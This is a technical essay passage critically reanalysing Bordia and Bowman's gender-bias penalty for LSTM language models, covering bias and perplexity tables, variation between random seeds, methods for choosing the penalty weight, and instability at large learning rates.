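| 0.1 | 67.89 | 0.65 | 2.26 | 0.82 | 3.11 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 69.07 | 0.70 | 2.25 | 0.88 | 3.17 | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | 69.36 | 0.65 | 2.07 | 0.84 | 2.98 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
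| 1 | 69.56 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 0.92 | 3.21 | 0.27 | −0.08 |

CNN/Daily Mail:

| λ | Perplexity | μ, fixed | μ, infinite | σ, fixed | σ, infinite | β, fixed | β, infinite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 1.05 | | |
| 0 | 118.01 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 116.49 | 0.38 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 1.38 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 116.19 | 0.34 | 0.79 | 0.48 | 1.31 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
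| 0.8 | 121.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.56 | 1.57 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 120.55 | 0.62 | 1.71 | 0.83 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 0.31 |

### Bias with the fixed window

With the fixed window, the tables broadly fit the claim that bias falls and then rises again as the weight grows. On each corpus, μ, σ and β all reach their lowest values at the same weight: 0.01 on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2, and 0.5 on CNN/Daily Mail. All three measures come from the same generated text, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent measures would be.

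Bordia and Bowman describe the measures as lower at small weights than in the training data. But on the Penn Treebank, μ drops from 0.83 in the training data to 0.74 in the model trained without a penalty, so only the further drop to 0.63 could be an effect of the penalty. Measured from the unpenalised model, μ falls by 15% on the Penn Treebank, 13% on WikiText-2 and 33% on CNN/Daily Mail.

The tables support the rise at the largest weight a little better. On all three corpora, the model trained at λ = 1 has the highest fixed-window μ. If the weight made no difference and the order were random, this would happen once in 245 times (7 × 7 × 5). That figure overstates the evidence, because one picks out such a pattern only after seeing the numbers, and because the pattern does not hold for the infinite window on the Penn Treebank.

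μ also appears noisy on WikiText-2. As the weight goes from 0.1 to 0.5, 0.8 and 1, μ goes from 0.65 to 0.70, back to 0.65 and then to 0.74, which a smooth effect of the weight would not produce. These swings of 0.05 to 0.09 are similar in size to the whole drop from λ = 0 to the supposed best weight, which is 0.09.

The position of the minimum is uncertain for other reasons too. There are no runs between 0.01 and 0.1 or between 0.1 and 0.5. On CNN/Daily Mail there are also none between 0 and 0.1, so a minimum at 0.01, as on the other two corpora, would have been missed. On the Penn Treebank, 0.01 and 0.1 are practically tied at 0.63 and 0.64. The lowest of several noisy results is usually low partly by chance, so a second run at the same weight would probably show a smaller reduction.

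### Perplexity

Perplexity changes differently on each corpus. On the Penn Treebank it barely changes, from 62.56 at λ = 0 to 62.63 at λ = 1, with a high of 63.36 in between. On WikiText-2 it stays within 0.22 of its starting value up to λ = 0.1, then rises to 69.56, an increase of 2.8%. On CNN/Daily Mail it first improves by 1.5% and then worsens, by 2.5% at λ = 0.8 and 2.2% at λ = 1.

Bordia and Bowman conclude that lower bias comes at the price of higher perplexity. They reason that an unbiased model gives male and female words equal probability, which must make its predictions worse. Their own tables show almost no such price at the weights with the lowest bias:

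| Corpus | λ with lowest fixed-window μ | Change in μ | Change in perplexity | Change in perplexity at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.01 | −15% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.01 | −13% | +0.2% | +2.8% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.5 | −33% | −1.5% | +2.2% |

Raising λ from 0.01 to 1 increases the bias measure μ on both WikiText-2 and the Penn Treebank, so the larger weight does not trade worse predictions for less bias. Perplexity also rises on WikiText-2. On the Penn Treebank, perplexity falls slightly while μ rises by a third, so worse prediction cannot explain the return of bias there.

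### Bias with the infinite window

With the infinite window, the penalty increased bias, as measured by μ, at every weight on two of the three corpora. On the Penn Treebank, μ is lowest of the seven models without the penalty, at 2.23, and highest at λ = 0.8, at 3.43. On CNN/Daily Mail, μ rises from 0.43 without the penalty to 0.85 at the smallest weight tested and 1.71 at λ = 1. Bordia and Bowman write that μ and σ follow the same pattern with the infinite window, but they do not on these two corpora.

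μ falls only on WikiText-2, from 3.48 to 1.88 at λ = 0.01. At larger weights, including λ = 1, it stays between 2.07 and 2.32.

β with the infinite window turns negative at λ = 1 on the Penn Treebank (−0.30) and WikiText-2 (−0.08). Bordia and Bowman interpret a negative β as an inversion of bias, where words that lean female in the training text lean male in the generated text. The fixed window gives no sign of this. On the same generated texts, it puts β at 0.38 and 0.27, close to the unpenalised values. A reversal that appears under one definition of "near" and vanishes under the other may well be an artefact of the extreme scores that rare words get. Bordia and Bowman's slides include charts of β for WikiText-2, but these stop at λ = 0.8 and so leave out the negative value.

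### How much perplexity varies between identical runs

Two training runs with the same settings give different models, because the initial parameters and other parts of training are random. Bordia and Bowman report one result per weight, with no repeated runs or error bars, so the sweep alone is not enough to separate the effect of the weight from chance. Their 19 training runs, most of them 750 epochs long, were already a lot of work for a student research workshop paper.

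Repeated runs of similar models also show how much perplexity varies. In *Fraternal Dropout*, Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017) trained the AWD-LSTM on the Penn Treebank with ten random seeds and obtained a test perplexity of 58.32 ± 0.14. In *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020) trained it five times each on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2. Their standard errors imply standard deviations between runs of about 0.63 and 0.54, respectively. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) put the variation for their own LSTMs at about 0.4 and 0.5 on the same corpora, and judged a gap of 1.0 between two models to be statistically robust.

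By this standard the Penn Treebank sweep shows no effect on perplexity. Its seven values have a standard deviation of 0.31, about what one would expect from seven runs at the same weight. The rise in perplexity on WikiText-2 is probably real. The three largest weights give perplexities 1.40, 1.69 and 1.89 above the baseline, while the other penalised models are all within 0.22 of it.

CNN/Daily Mail is harder to judge because none of these studies repeated runs on it. If perplexity varied there by up to 1%, as it did in Mahto and colleagues' Penn Treebank runs, two runs with the same settings could easily differ by 1.7 points. The improvement of 1.8 at λ = 0.5 might then be due to chance, but the rise of 3.0 at λ = 0.8 is harder to explain that way.

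Using the same random seed for every weight would not solve the problem. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a small recurrent network on the Penn Treebank 100 times for each source of randomness and found standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.20 in perplexity. They then kept all the randomness fixed and changed a single initial parameter by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The resulting models varied about as much as models with different initial values. Changing λ alters every training step, so it would cause at least as much variation.

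The software version also affects perplexity. Mahto and colleagues' baseline had a perplexity of 61.40 on the Penn Treebank with a recent version of the PyTorch library and 58.98 with an older one. This is a second possible reason for Bordia and Bowman's weak baseline on that corpus. Untied embeddings would also be enough to explain it, since Melis and colleagues found that untying raised their models' perplexity by about 6 points. Either way, all runs in a sweep should use the same software.

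Perplexity varies less between seeds in current models trained on much more text. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.04, or at most 0.25%, at a perplexity of about 16, across three seeds for each of several 135-million-parameter transformers. A sweep of the penalty weight on such a model could therefore detect a much smaller rise in perplexity than Bordia and Bowman could.

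### How much bias varies between identical runs

Bias can vary far more than accuracy between copies of the same model. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained 25 copies of BERT, a transformer that learns by filling in hidden words. On top of each copy, they trained a system that decides whom a pronoun refers to. They measured bias as the correlation between the system's gender preferences for 60 occupations and the real share of women in those jobs. Accuracy was nearly the same for all copies, at 62.6% ± 1.2%, but the bias correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7.

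They also tested a debiasing method that swaps male and female pronouns in the training text. Continuing to train each of the 25 copies on swapped text lowered the average correlation from 0.42 to 0.26, a clear drop when each copy was compared before and after. Training 25 new models from scratch on swapped text gave an average of 0.19, about a quarter lower still, but this further reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Bordia and Bowman also trained their models from scratch, but they compared only one model with one other. The two studies measure bias differently, so comparing them is only a rough guide, but a 13% drop in μ between two single runs is weak evidence that bias fell.

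Scores for individual words are not stable either. Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, compared five BERT runs on 923 professions, scoring each profession by the ratio of the probabilities of "he" and "she" in sentences such as "he is a nurse". Between runs, the scores correlated at only about 0.60. In RoBERTa, a related model, the scores kept fluctuating long after the training loss had levelled off. The standard deviation over these late checkpoints was between 21% and 95% of the average score, depending on the profession. The choice of when to stop training can therefore change the measured bias even when perplexity no longer changes.

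Models that predict the next word show a similar contrast. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) studied ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent between runs, but gender bias measures varied widely. The researchers attribute this variation to unreliable benchmarks, with too few or poorly written test items, rather than to real differences in bias.

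However, in *Assessing the Reliability of Word Embedding Gender Bias Measures*, Du, Fang and Nguyen (2021) trained simple word vectors, like those of Bolukbasi and colleagues, with 32 seeds and found that most words' bias scores were consistent across seeds. Very low reliability was rare, affecting 0.1% of words in the full vocabulary, about ten times the rate among frequent words. But their smallest corpus had 137 million words, more than a hundred times the size of the Penn Treebank, and they scored the vectors directly, without generating any text.

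*Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) points out that scores may be inconsistent because the measure is unreliable or because different seeds really produce models with different amounts of bias. For a sweep, generating a second million words from the same trained model takes little compute and can tell these apart. If μ changes a lot between the two samples, the measure is noisy and more text will help. If μ hardly changes between samples but differs between training runs, only more runs will help. Bordia and Bowman report neither check.

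### The word-level tables

Bordia and Bowman also list scores for individual words from WikiText-2 and CNN/Daily Mail, and many of them move towards zero. The score for "manager" goes from −1.60 without a penalty to −0.04 at λ = 0.01. But they chose words that people commonly see as gendered and that showed a prominent debiasing effect.

The selection is visible in the two WikiText-2 tables, where all 34 words score further from zero in the unpenalised model's text than in the training text, even though words in general score closer to zero. Words picked for extreme scores in one run will tend to have milder scores in any other run, with or without a penalty. Between λ = 0 and λ = 0.01, the average absolute score of the 20 words that lean male drops by 73%, from 1.26 to 0.34, while μ for all words together drops by 13%.

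Many of these scores also seem to come from tiny counts. Without a penalty, "Boston", "Edward", "Henry", "idea" and "university" all score exactly −1.06, and "cousin", "readers", "talent", "wore" and "Zenobia" all score 0.88. Scores based on large counts would rarely coincide like this. The values fit a reading in which 0.88 means equal numbers of female and male neighbours, −1.06 means one female neighbour to seven male ones, and −2.06, the score of "Peter" and "failed", means one to nineteen. If the actual counts were one and seven, the standard error of −1.06 would be 1.07, and one more female neighbour would move the score to −0.37.

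On CNN/Daily Mail, the scores of individual words rise and fall as the weight grows. "Crying", one of the words Bordia and Bowman highlight, scores 0.70 at λ = 0, 0.19 at 0.1, 0.57 at 0.5, 0.17 at 0.8 and 0.87 at 1.

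## Choosing the weight, and why a best value exists

Part of the pattern in the sweeps is not specific to gender. Adding almost any penalty to a model's loss with a small weight noticeably reduces the penalised quantity and barely worsens prediction. A few lines of algebra explain this, but they don't explain why bias would return at large weights.

### Why a small weight is nearly free

The cross-entropy is flat at its minimum, so a small change to the word vectors barely affects it. Training on cross-entropy alone does nothing to minimise the penalty, so the penalty still has a slope at that point. A small step can therefore reduce the penalty by much more than it raises the cross-entropy.

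Consider a step of length d in a direction that lowers the penalty. The penalty falls by about gd, where g is its slope. The cross-entropy rises by about ½hd², where h is its curvature, or how sharply it bends upward. Training with a penalty weight λ minimises ½hd² − λgd, which is lowest at d = λg/h. At that point

- the penalty has fallen by λg²/h, in proportion to λ;
- the cross-entropy has risen by ½λ²g²/h, in proportion to λ².

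A weight ten times smaller achieves a tenth of the reduction and raises cross-entropy by a hundredth as much. These approximations fail for large weights, but at every minimum, removing the last small amount of penalty raises cross-entropy by exactly λ times that amount. If the increase were smaller, removing more penalty would lower the total loss. So λ sets how much extra cross-entropy is accepted for removing a little more gender from the vectors.

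### The case of one coordinate

Suppose "nurse" has a single gender component, p, and the model predicts best when p is 1. Let the cross-entropy loss be ½(p − 1)² and the penalty λp². The derivative of their sum is (p − 1) + 2λp, which is zero at p = 1/(1 + 2λ).

| λ | p | Squared component, p² | Cost in cross-entropy, ½(p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.909 | 0.826 | 0.004 |
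| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.008 | 0.413 |
| Very large | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

At λ = 0.05, the penalty removes 17% of the squared component and raises the language-modeling loss by less than 1% of the largest possible increase. At λ = 0.5, it removes 75% and raises the loss by a quarter of that maximum. Raising λ to 5 removes most of the rest but more than triples the increase in loss. Above 5, almost nothing is left to remove, so the loss levels off.

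This model has a best compromise once someone decides how much bias matters relative to cross-entropy. If one unit of p² does as much harm as v units of cross-entropy, the total harm is ½(p − 1)² + vp², and training at λ = v minimises it. Two people who choose different values of v will therefore choose different weights, each best by that person's own standard.

But the model does not explain why bias would rise again, since p² falls all the way. Nor is this peculiar to the example. Take two weights a and b, with b larger, and let L and P be the cross-entropy and the unweighted penalty at the best solution for each. Each solution is the best for its own weight, so

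L_a + aP_a ≤ L_b + aP_b and L_b + bP_b ≤ L_a + bP_a.

Adding the two lines and cancelling gives (b − a)(P_b − P_a) ≤ 0, so the penalty at the larger weight cannot be higher. This holds for a loss of any shape, provided training finds the true minimum and the penalty is a fixed function of the parameters. The second condition fails slightly when the code treats the subspace B as a constant within each step.

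Other debiasing methods often show this steady trade-off. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026), which adjusts an already trained Llama-3.1 model, reports a grid search in which stronger settings tended to remove more bias and damage language modelling more. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports a peak, with a performance score of 81.7 at moderate constraints and 80.6 at strong ones. It suggests that excessive penalties may make the model less useful. In that case, the peak would mark the best compromise between reducing bias and keeping the model useful, rather than a point beyond which bias returns.

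The trade-off between bias and perplexity need not be gradual. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) gives an example of an abrupt one, which minimises cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to a limit on sin x. If a penalty c·sin x replaces the limit, every c below 1 gives x = π/2, the same result as with no penalty, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, where sin x is zero. No c gives a solution in between. A neural network's loss is not convex either, so bias and perplexity could in principle stay flat as the weight increases and then jump.

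### Why bias might rise again

Several mechanisms could make measured bias rise at large weights. All of the following are hypotheses, and Bordia and Bowman tested none of them.

The penalty and the bias score may measure different things, since the penalty acts on input vectors and the score counts words in generated text. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) makes a similar point about systems built on finished word vectors. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that intrinsic and extrinsic metrics had mostly been measuring different biases. When they matched the words used in both kinds of metric, they found moderate to high correlations in some settings and little or none in others.

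The closest evidence comes from *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, which trained a language model with Bordia and Bowman's penalty at a tuned weight. The total difference between occupation words' distances to male and female words fell by 29%, but a measure much like μ, taken from the generated text, rose by 17%, from 0.282 to 0.329. These are single runs, but they show bias falling in the embeddings and rising in the generated text.

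Gender information may also move to other parts of the model. Prost (2019), in *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification*, found that removing the gender direction from neutral words can make an occupation classifier more biased, because it leaves "a less noisy channel" for gender. The same could happen here. As λ grows, words like "table" and "doctor" lose their component in the subspace, so what the later layers find there comes increasingly from words like "she" and "his". The unpenalised output embeddings could use this cleaner signal to favour "nurse" after "she".

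Training may also fail to reach the minimum. A strong penalty with a large learning rate can make each step overshoot, and then the argument that the penalty always falls no longer applies.

The rise may also come simply from smaller counts. Bordia and Bowman's appendix lists scores for 120 words across two corpora. At λ = 1, 13 of them have no score, while only one score is missing across all the other weights. A missing score probably means that the word did not occur near words of both genders, so the text generated at λ = 1 may contain fewer gendered words, or just less text. Smaller counts alone would push μ up. The evidence is weak because the words were hand-picked, but it is easy to report the number of gendered words in each sample.

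Bordia and Bowman do not report the unweighted penalty at the end of each run, but recording it would separate most of these explanations. If the penalty keeps falling while μ rises, the cause is in the measurement or in a part of the model that the penalty does not act on. If the penalty also rises, training has gone wrong.

### What equal pronouns have to cost

Bordia and Bowman's argument that equal probabilities must raise perplexity leaves open by how much, but one can estimate it. Suppose that in some contexts the real text continues with "he" 90% of the time and "she" 10%, and that the model has learned this. Forcing it to 50/50 costs

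0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

on average for each such choice. If 1% of all words in the text are choices of this kind, which is an assumption, the average cost is 0.0053 bits per word. Perplexity is 2 to the power of the cross-entropy in bits, so it rises by a factor of 2^0.0053, or about 0.4%. On WikiText-2 that would be a quarter of a point, well within the variation between identical runs.

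Perplexity on WikiText-2 rose by 2.8% at λ = 1, or 0.040 bits per word. To account for this, 90/10 choices would have to make up 7.5% of the text. Even if the penalty forced pronouns that the model had predicted with certainty down to 50/50, adding one bit each, those pronouns would have to make up at least 4% of all words. Many pronouns follow a name or another pronoun that makes the gender clear, and a fair model should still predict those confidently. Most of the 2.8% therefore probably comes from something else. The subspace may contain information besides gender that helps prediction, or the penalty may disturb training.

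The gender-equalising study offers a more direct test, because its loss term acts on the word probabilities themselves. At every position, the term adds λ times the average absolute log ratio between the probabilities of paired words, such as "actor" and "actress". The study trained a two-layer LSTM on about 8 million words of the Daily Mail.

| λ on the equalising term | Perplexity | Change |
|---|---|---|
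| 0 | 117.8 | |
| 0.01 | 118.6 | +0.6% |
| 0.1 | 118.7 | +0.7% |
| 0.5 | 120.3 | +2.1% |
| 0.8 | 119.8 | +1.7% |
| 1 | 121.0 | +2.7% |
| 2 | 123.2 | +4.6% |

Perplexity therefore changes in the expected direction, and at small weights the size of the change is close to the estimate. At λ = 0.01, the model already gave paired male and female words nearly equal probabilities after occupation prompts such as "The doctor is a". The average factor between them fell from about 4.2 to about 1.1, while perplexity rose by 0.6%. Larger weights keep evening out these probabilities even where the context makes the gender clear, which may be why perplexity keeps rising.

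"Bound to increase" is still too strong a description of the effect on perplexity. The same researchers also trained a model with the equalising term at λ = 0.5 on the original text plus a copy with all gendered words swapped. This model gave paired words practically equal probabilities after occupations, and its perplexity was 118.0, only 0.1% above the baseline. The swapped copy doubles the training text, which may have offset any increase in perplexity from the equalising term.

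### How a penalty can lower perplexity

In the same study, perplexity fell to 114.4 with the projection penalty, 2.9% below the baseline. The researchers call this "a slight regularization effect". Bordia and Bowman's CNN/Daily Mail models also improved at first, by up to 1.5%.

The penalty could still lower perplexity, because the algebra concerns the loss on the training text, while perplexity is measured on held-out text. A model can learn associations that hold only by chance in its training text. If a rare word occurs five times, each time near "he", the model will give its embedding a male component that does not help predict new text, and the penalty shrinks that component.

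The one-coordinate example shows the effect if the best value of p is 1 for the training text but 0.8 for held-out text, with a held-out loss of ½(p − 0.8)². Without a penalty, p is 1 and the held-out loss is 0.020. At λ = 0.125, p is 0.8 and the loss is zero. At λ = 1/3, p is 0.6 and the loss is back at 0.020, and it keeps rising with larger λ. So held-out perplexity can have its own best weight, even when bias is ignored.

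One can test whether such an improvement has anything to do with gender by training another model with an equally strong penalty on randomly chosen directions, using as many directions as the bias subspace has dimensions. If this model's perplexity falls as much, the gain comes from ordinary regularisation, and a different regulariser might give a larger gain.

### A procedure for choosing the weight

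Penalty weights are harder to tune than most settings. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, the effect of changing a weight is hard to predict, and a good value for one model or task often fails on another. In one of their examples, the goal was a network with half its parameters removed. It took seven full training runs to find a penalty weight that came within one percentage point. The following procedure needs more runs than that, because both bias and perplexity are noisy:

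1. Before training, choose the bias measure and the largest acceptable rise in perplexity.
2. Train several models at λ = 0 with different random seeds, to see how much both measures vary.
3. Train at weights a factor of ten apart, from one that barely reduces the unweighted penalty to one that nearly eliminates it, again with several seeds each.
4. Add weights about a factor of three apart around the point where bias stops falling.
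5. Discard every weight whose average perplexity is over the budget. Among the rest, take the smallest weight whose average bias is within one standard error of the lowest.
6. Train new models at that weight with fresh seeds, and report their results on test text that played no part in the choice.

The grid should be logarithmic because the transition spans a wide range of weights. In the one-coordinate example, p falls from 0.9 to 0.1 as λ rises from 0.056 to 4.5, a factor of 81. Three of Bordia and Bowman's six non-zero weights on the Penn Treebank and WikiText-2 lie between 0.5 and 1, and we learn little from three runs in so narrow a range. The last step guards against choosing a weight that scored best by chance.

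The number of seeds needed depends on the bias measure. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared ten models of 410 million parameters that differ only in their seed. The overall bias scores had standard deviations of 1.21 percentage points on CrowS-Pairs and 0.84 on StereoSet, two standard collections of stereotyped sentences. With three seeds per weight, the difference between two averages on CrowS-Pairs would have a standard error of about 1 point, so a drop of less than 2 points would be weak evidence of a real reduction in bias. Scores for single types of bias can vary much more. The ten models differed by up to 19.44 points on physical appearance, compared with 3.94 on CrowS-Pairs as a whole.

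Training many models with different seeds and keeping the fairest does not help. Yahia and colleagues found that the seeds that scored closest to neutral on one benchmark were not the same as those that did so on the other.

### Setting a perplexity budget

Fixing a perplexity budget in advance stops perplexity from creeping up as each further reduction in bias seems worth a small increase. *FORGE* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for repairing biased behaviour in trained models and compares it with ordinary fine-tuning. The researchers tried four budgets while fine-tuning GPT-2, a small transformer from 2019, to check whether ordinary fine-tuning would do better with a limit on perplexity. They stopped training once held-out perplexity exceeded a set multiple of its original value, or earlier if bias stopped improving.

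| Budget, as a multiple of original perplexity | Last epoch | Actual rise in perplexity | Reduction in bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1 | 22.9% | 82.6% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 51.8% | 79.0% |
| 2 | 4 | 136.3% | 89.3% |
| 3 | 6 | 224.7% | 88.2% |
| No budget | | 407.2% | 92.3% |

The tightest budget kept about nine-tenths of the bias reduction with an eighteenth of the perplexity increase. All four runs overshot their budgets because the rule takes effect only after perplexity has exceeded the budget. Overshooting is not a problem in a sweep over λ, because one can discard any weight that exceeds the budget.

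These runs differ from training with a projection penalty in almost every other way. The budget sets when training stops, not how strong the penalty is. The training loss lowers the probability of toxic continuations to a few dozen prompts and can change every parameter of the model. Bias here means that the model's continuations are more toxic for some gender groups than for others. Hsu and colleagues attribute the unlimited run's low bias to a collapse of the model's language, which is a good reason to always read bias scores alongside perplexity.

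Their budgets are also far too loose for a projection penalty, which raised perplexity by less than 3% at every weight that Bordia and Bowman tried. A budget of about 1% seems more reasonable because it leaves room for the estimated 0.4% increase from equal pronouns. A much smaller budget would be hard to check. Given the variation that Mahto and colleagues found on the Penn Treebank, the difference in average perplexity between two weights would have a standard error of about 0.6% even with five seeds per weight.

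With a 1% budget and the fixed-window μ, the WikiText-2 sweep would lead to λ = 0.01, though the sweep has only one run per weight. On the Penn Treebank and CNN/Daily Mail, measuring bias with the infinite window would lead to no penalty. The bias measure therefore also has to be chosen before seeing the results.

### Looking for the bend in the curve

Another way to choose the weight is to plot bias against performance for each value and look for the bend, where further debiasing starts to reduce performance noticeably more. *COFT* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) sweeps its weight on validation data and takes the smallest value within 2% of the bend. Preferring the smallest is sensible because early reductions in bias lower performance less than later ones.

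COFT changes how a trained model picks its words, without further training. At each step, the model scores the possible next words twice, once with the original prompt and once with words such as "he" or "Latino" masked, and COFT combines the two sets of scores using a weight λ. This weight ranges from 0, which uses only the original prompt, to 1, which uses only the masked one. Unlike a penalty weight, λ has a fixed range with a clear meaning at both ends, and testing another value requires only generating new text, without retraining the model.

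Even so, the bend is hard to locate. One of the paper's tables lists a chosen λ of 0.60 for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, while another lists an average of 0.41 across nine tasks for the same model and rule, with a standard deviation of only 0.03. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two values are 0.60 and 0.39.

The one-coordinate example suggests why, because its curve of squared component against language-modeling loss has slope −1/λ at the point for weight λ. The curve therefore flattens steadily as λ grows and has no corner, so where a bend appears depends on the scales of the axes. A budget or a stated exchange rate between bias and perplexity is easier to defend, and the rule in step 5 at least uses the measured noise to define "near the lowest".

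### When a sweep goes up and down

Sweeps with few runs often produce curves that invite an explanation. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis*, fine-tuned a model that reads images and text to detect glaucoma, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. In their FR-LoRA method, the penalty is λ times the gap between the best-served and worst-served ethnic groups, measured by the average probability the model gives to the correct diagnosis. They then evaluated the gap in accuracy:

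| λ | Overall accuracy | Accuracy gap between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.50% | 3.80 points |
| 0.1 | 53.75% | 2.10 points |
| 0.5 | 53.55% | 6.04 points |
| 1 | 53.35% | 2.01 points |

They attribute the jump in the gap at λ = 0.5 to over-optimising for the Hispanic group at the expense of others, and recommend λ = 1. But two groups in the test set are very small. The published accuracies are consistent with 76 Hispanic patients and 108 of unknown ethnicity. Without a penalty, the model classified 43 of the 76 and 57 of the 108 correctly. At λ = 0.5, it classified 44 and 56 correctly. The whole increase in the gap, from 3.80 to 6.04 points, comes from two images. All runs used a single seed, and the values of λ were compared on the test images themselves.

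FR-LoRA penalises unequal performance directly, whereas a projection penalty acts on the geometry of word vectors and affects behaviour only indirectly. FR-LoRA also trains only a small set of added parameters, 0.24% of the model. In both methods, the quantity penalised differs from the quantity measured. Gu and colleagues penalise a gap in probabilities but measure a gap in correct answers. This mismatch might produce a real rise at some weights, but these four runs are not evidence of one.

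### Letting the weight adjust itself

When a requirement is not negotiable, Ramirez and colleagues suggest stating it as a limit and adjusting the weight λ during training instead of searching for a fixed value. After each step, λ goes up if the penalised quantity is above the limit and down if it is below, but never below zero. In their test, a classifier had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. No fixed weight on their grid hit the target, but adjusting λ during training did so over a wide range of step sizes for λ.

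For a projection penalty, the limit might be an average squared cosine of 0.001 between neutral words and the bias subspace. One run would be enough if we knew which squared cosine makes generated text acceptably fair, but nobody does, so one would have to sweep the limit instead of the weight. It may be more useful to minimise the penalty subject to a limit on the cross-entropy, since a developer can say how much prediction quality the application can lose. A model that meets that limit on the training text may still exceed it on held-out text. Ramirez and colleagues also accept that an ordinary penalty may suit a soft preference better, and debiasing is often treated as a soft preference.

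## When a large weight makes training unstable

Choosing a weight from a sweep assumes that every run came close to the minimum of its loss. At a large weight, a run may not. Bordia and Bowman suggest instability as a reason why β rises at large weights, but they never define it. The word could refer to any of three problems:

- Training steps overshoot: each correction to a word vector is so long that it carries the vector past its target.
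- Results vary between runs: two models trained at the same weight end up with different bias scores.
- The generated text degrades, and the bias score then measures mostly chance.

Smaller steps fix overshooting and more seeds average out the variation between runs, but neither helps when a score is computed from poor text. Bordia and Bowman do not distinguish these three problems, and they report no run that diverged. They label part of each sweep up to λ = 100 "Model Unstable" on their poster, but the perplexity axes end at 75 for the Penn Treebank, 80 for WikiText-2 and 145 for the Daily Mail. A diverging run would go far beyond those limits, since an untrained Penn Treebank model has a perplexity of about 10,000.

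### How much of the returning bias is noise

The published values of σ and β give a rough answer. The regression line behind β splits the variance of the word scores, σ², into two parts. One part follows the bias of the training text and equals β² times the variance of the training scores. The other part is scatter around the line. With the fixed window, the variance changes as follows between the weight with the lowest bias and λ = 1:

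| Corpus | Weights compared | Rise in σ² | Share of the rise that follows the training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.01 and 1 | 0.23 | 21% |
| WikiText-2 | 0.01 and 1 | 0.22 | 15% |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.5 and 1 | 0.46 | 5% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, most of the measured bias that returns looks like scatter. σ² triples from 0.23 to 0.69, but the part of it that follows the training text rises only from 0.02 to 0.04. If the model were relearning stereotypes from that text, this part should account for much more of the rise. The split is approximate, partly because Bordia and Bowman removed outliers before fitting the line.

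The scores of individual words also vary widely. On WikiText-2, the score of "partners" goes from −0.17 at λ = 0.8 to 3.22 at λ = 1, a 25-fold skew towards female neighbours. On CNN/Daily Mail, the score of "designer" goes from 0.53 to −1.53.

A lack of gendered words can also be mistaken for neutrality. For "fragile" at λ = 1, Bordia and Bowman print a passage of about 110 words in which the only gendered word is "son", and describe it as a large chunk of neutral text. A model that had become bad at predicting pronouns could produce the same passage, and "fragile" has no bias score at that weight.

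*Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* guards against this by scoring only words that occur more than 20 times with gendered words. This threshold is still low. The score of a word with ten female and ten male neighbours has a standard error of 0.45, so chance alone would give such words an average absolute score of about 0.36.

### When a step overshoots

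Suppose that B stays fixed and that plain gradient descent acts on the penalty alone. The gradient for a neutral word is 2λ times its projection onto the subspace, and each step subtracts η times the gradient. A component p therefore becomes

p − 2ηλp = (1 − 2ηλ)p.

If 2ηλ is below 1, the component shrinks and keeps its sign. When 2ηλ is between 1 and 2, the component changes sign at every step but still shrinks. Above 2, it changes sign and grows. The penalty therefore works only if λ is below 1/η. At Bordia and Bowman's learning rate of 30, the limit on λ is 0.033.

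The component of "nurse" in the earlier example was −0.411. At η = 30, it changes like this:

| λ | Factor per step, 1 − 60λ | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.94 | −0.386 | −0.363 |
| 0.01 | 0.4 | −0.164 | −0.066 |
| 0.1 | −5 | +2.06 | −10.3 |
| 0.5 | −29 | +11.9 | −346 |
| 1 | −59 | +24.3 | −1,431 |

At λ = 0.1, the first step overshoots and makes "nurse" five times as male as it was female. Each step also multiplies any difference between two runs by five, so a difference of 0.001 grows to 0.6 in four steps.

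The limit follows from a general rule about curvature. Gradient descent on the function ½Sx² multiplies x by 1 − ηS at each step, so it diverges if the curvature S exceeds 2/η (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, 2024). The penalty λp² has a curvature of 2λ, which gives the same limit. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) states the rule as a maximum learning rate, which here is 1/λ, so λ = 1 would require a learning rate below 1. The cross-entropy also has curvature, which normally lowers the limit a little.

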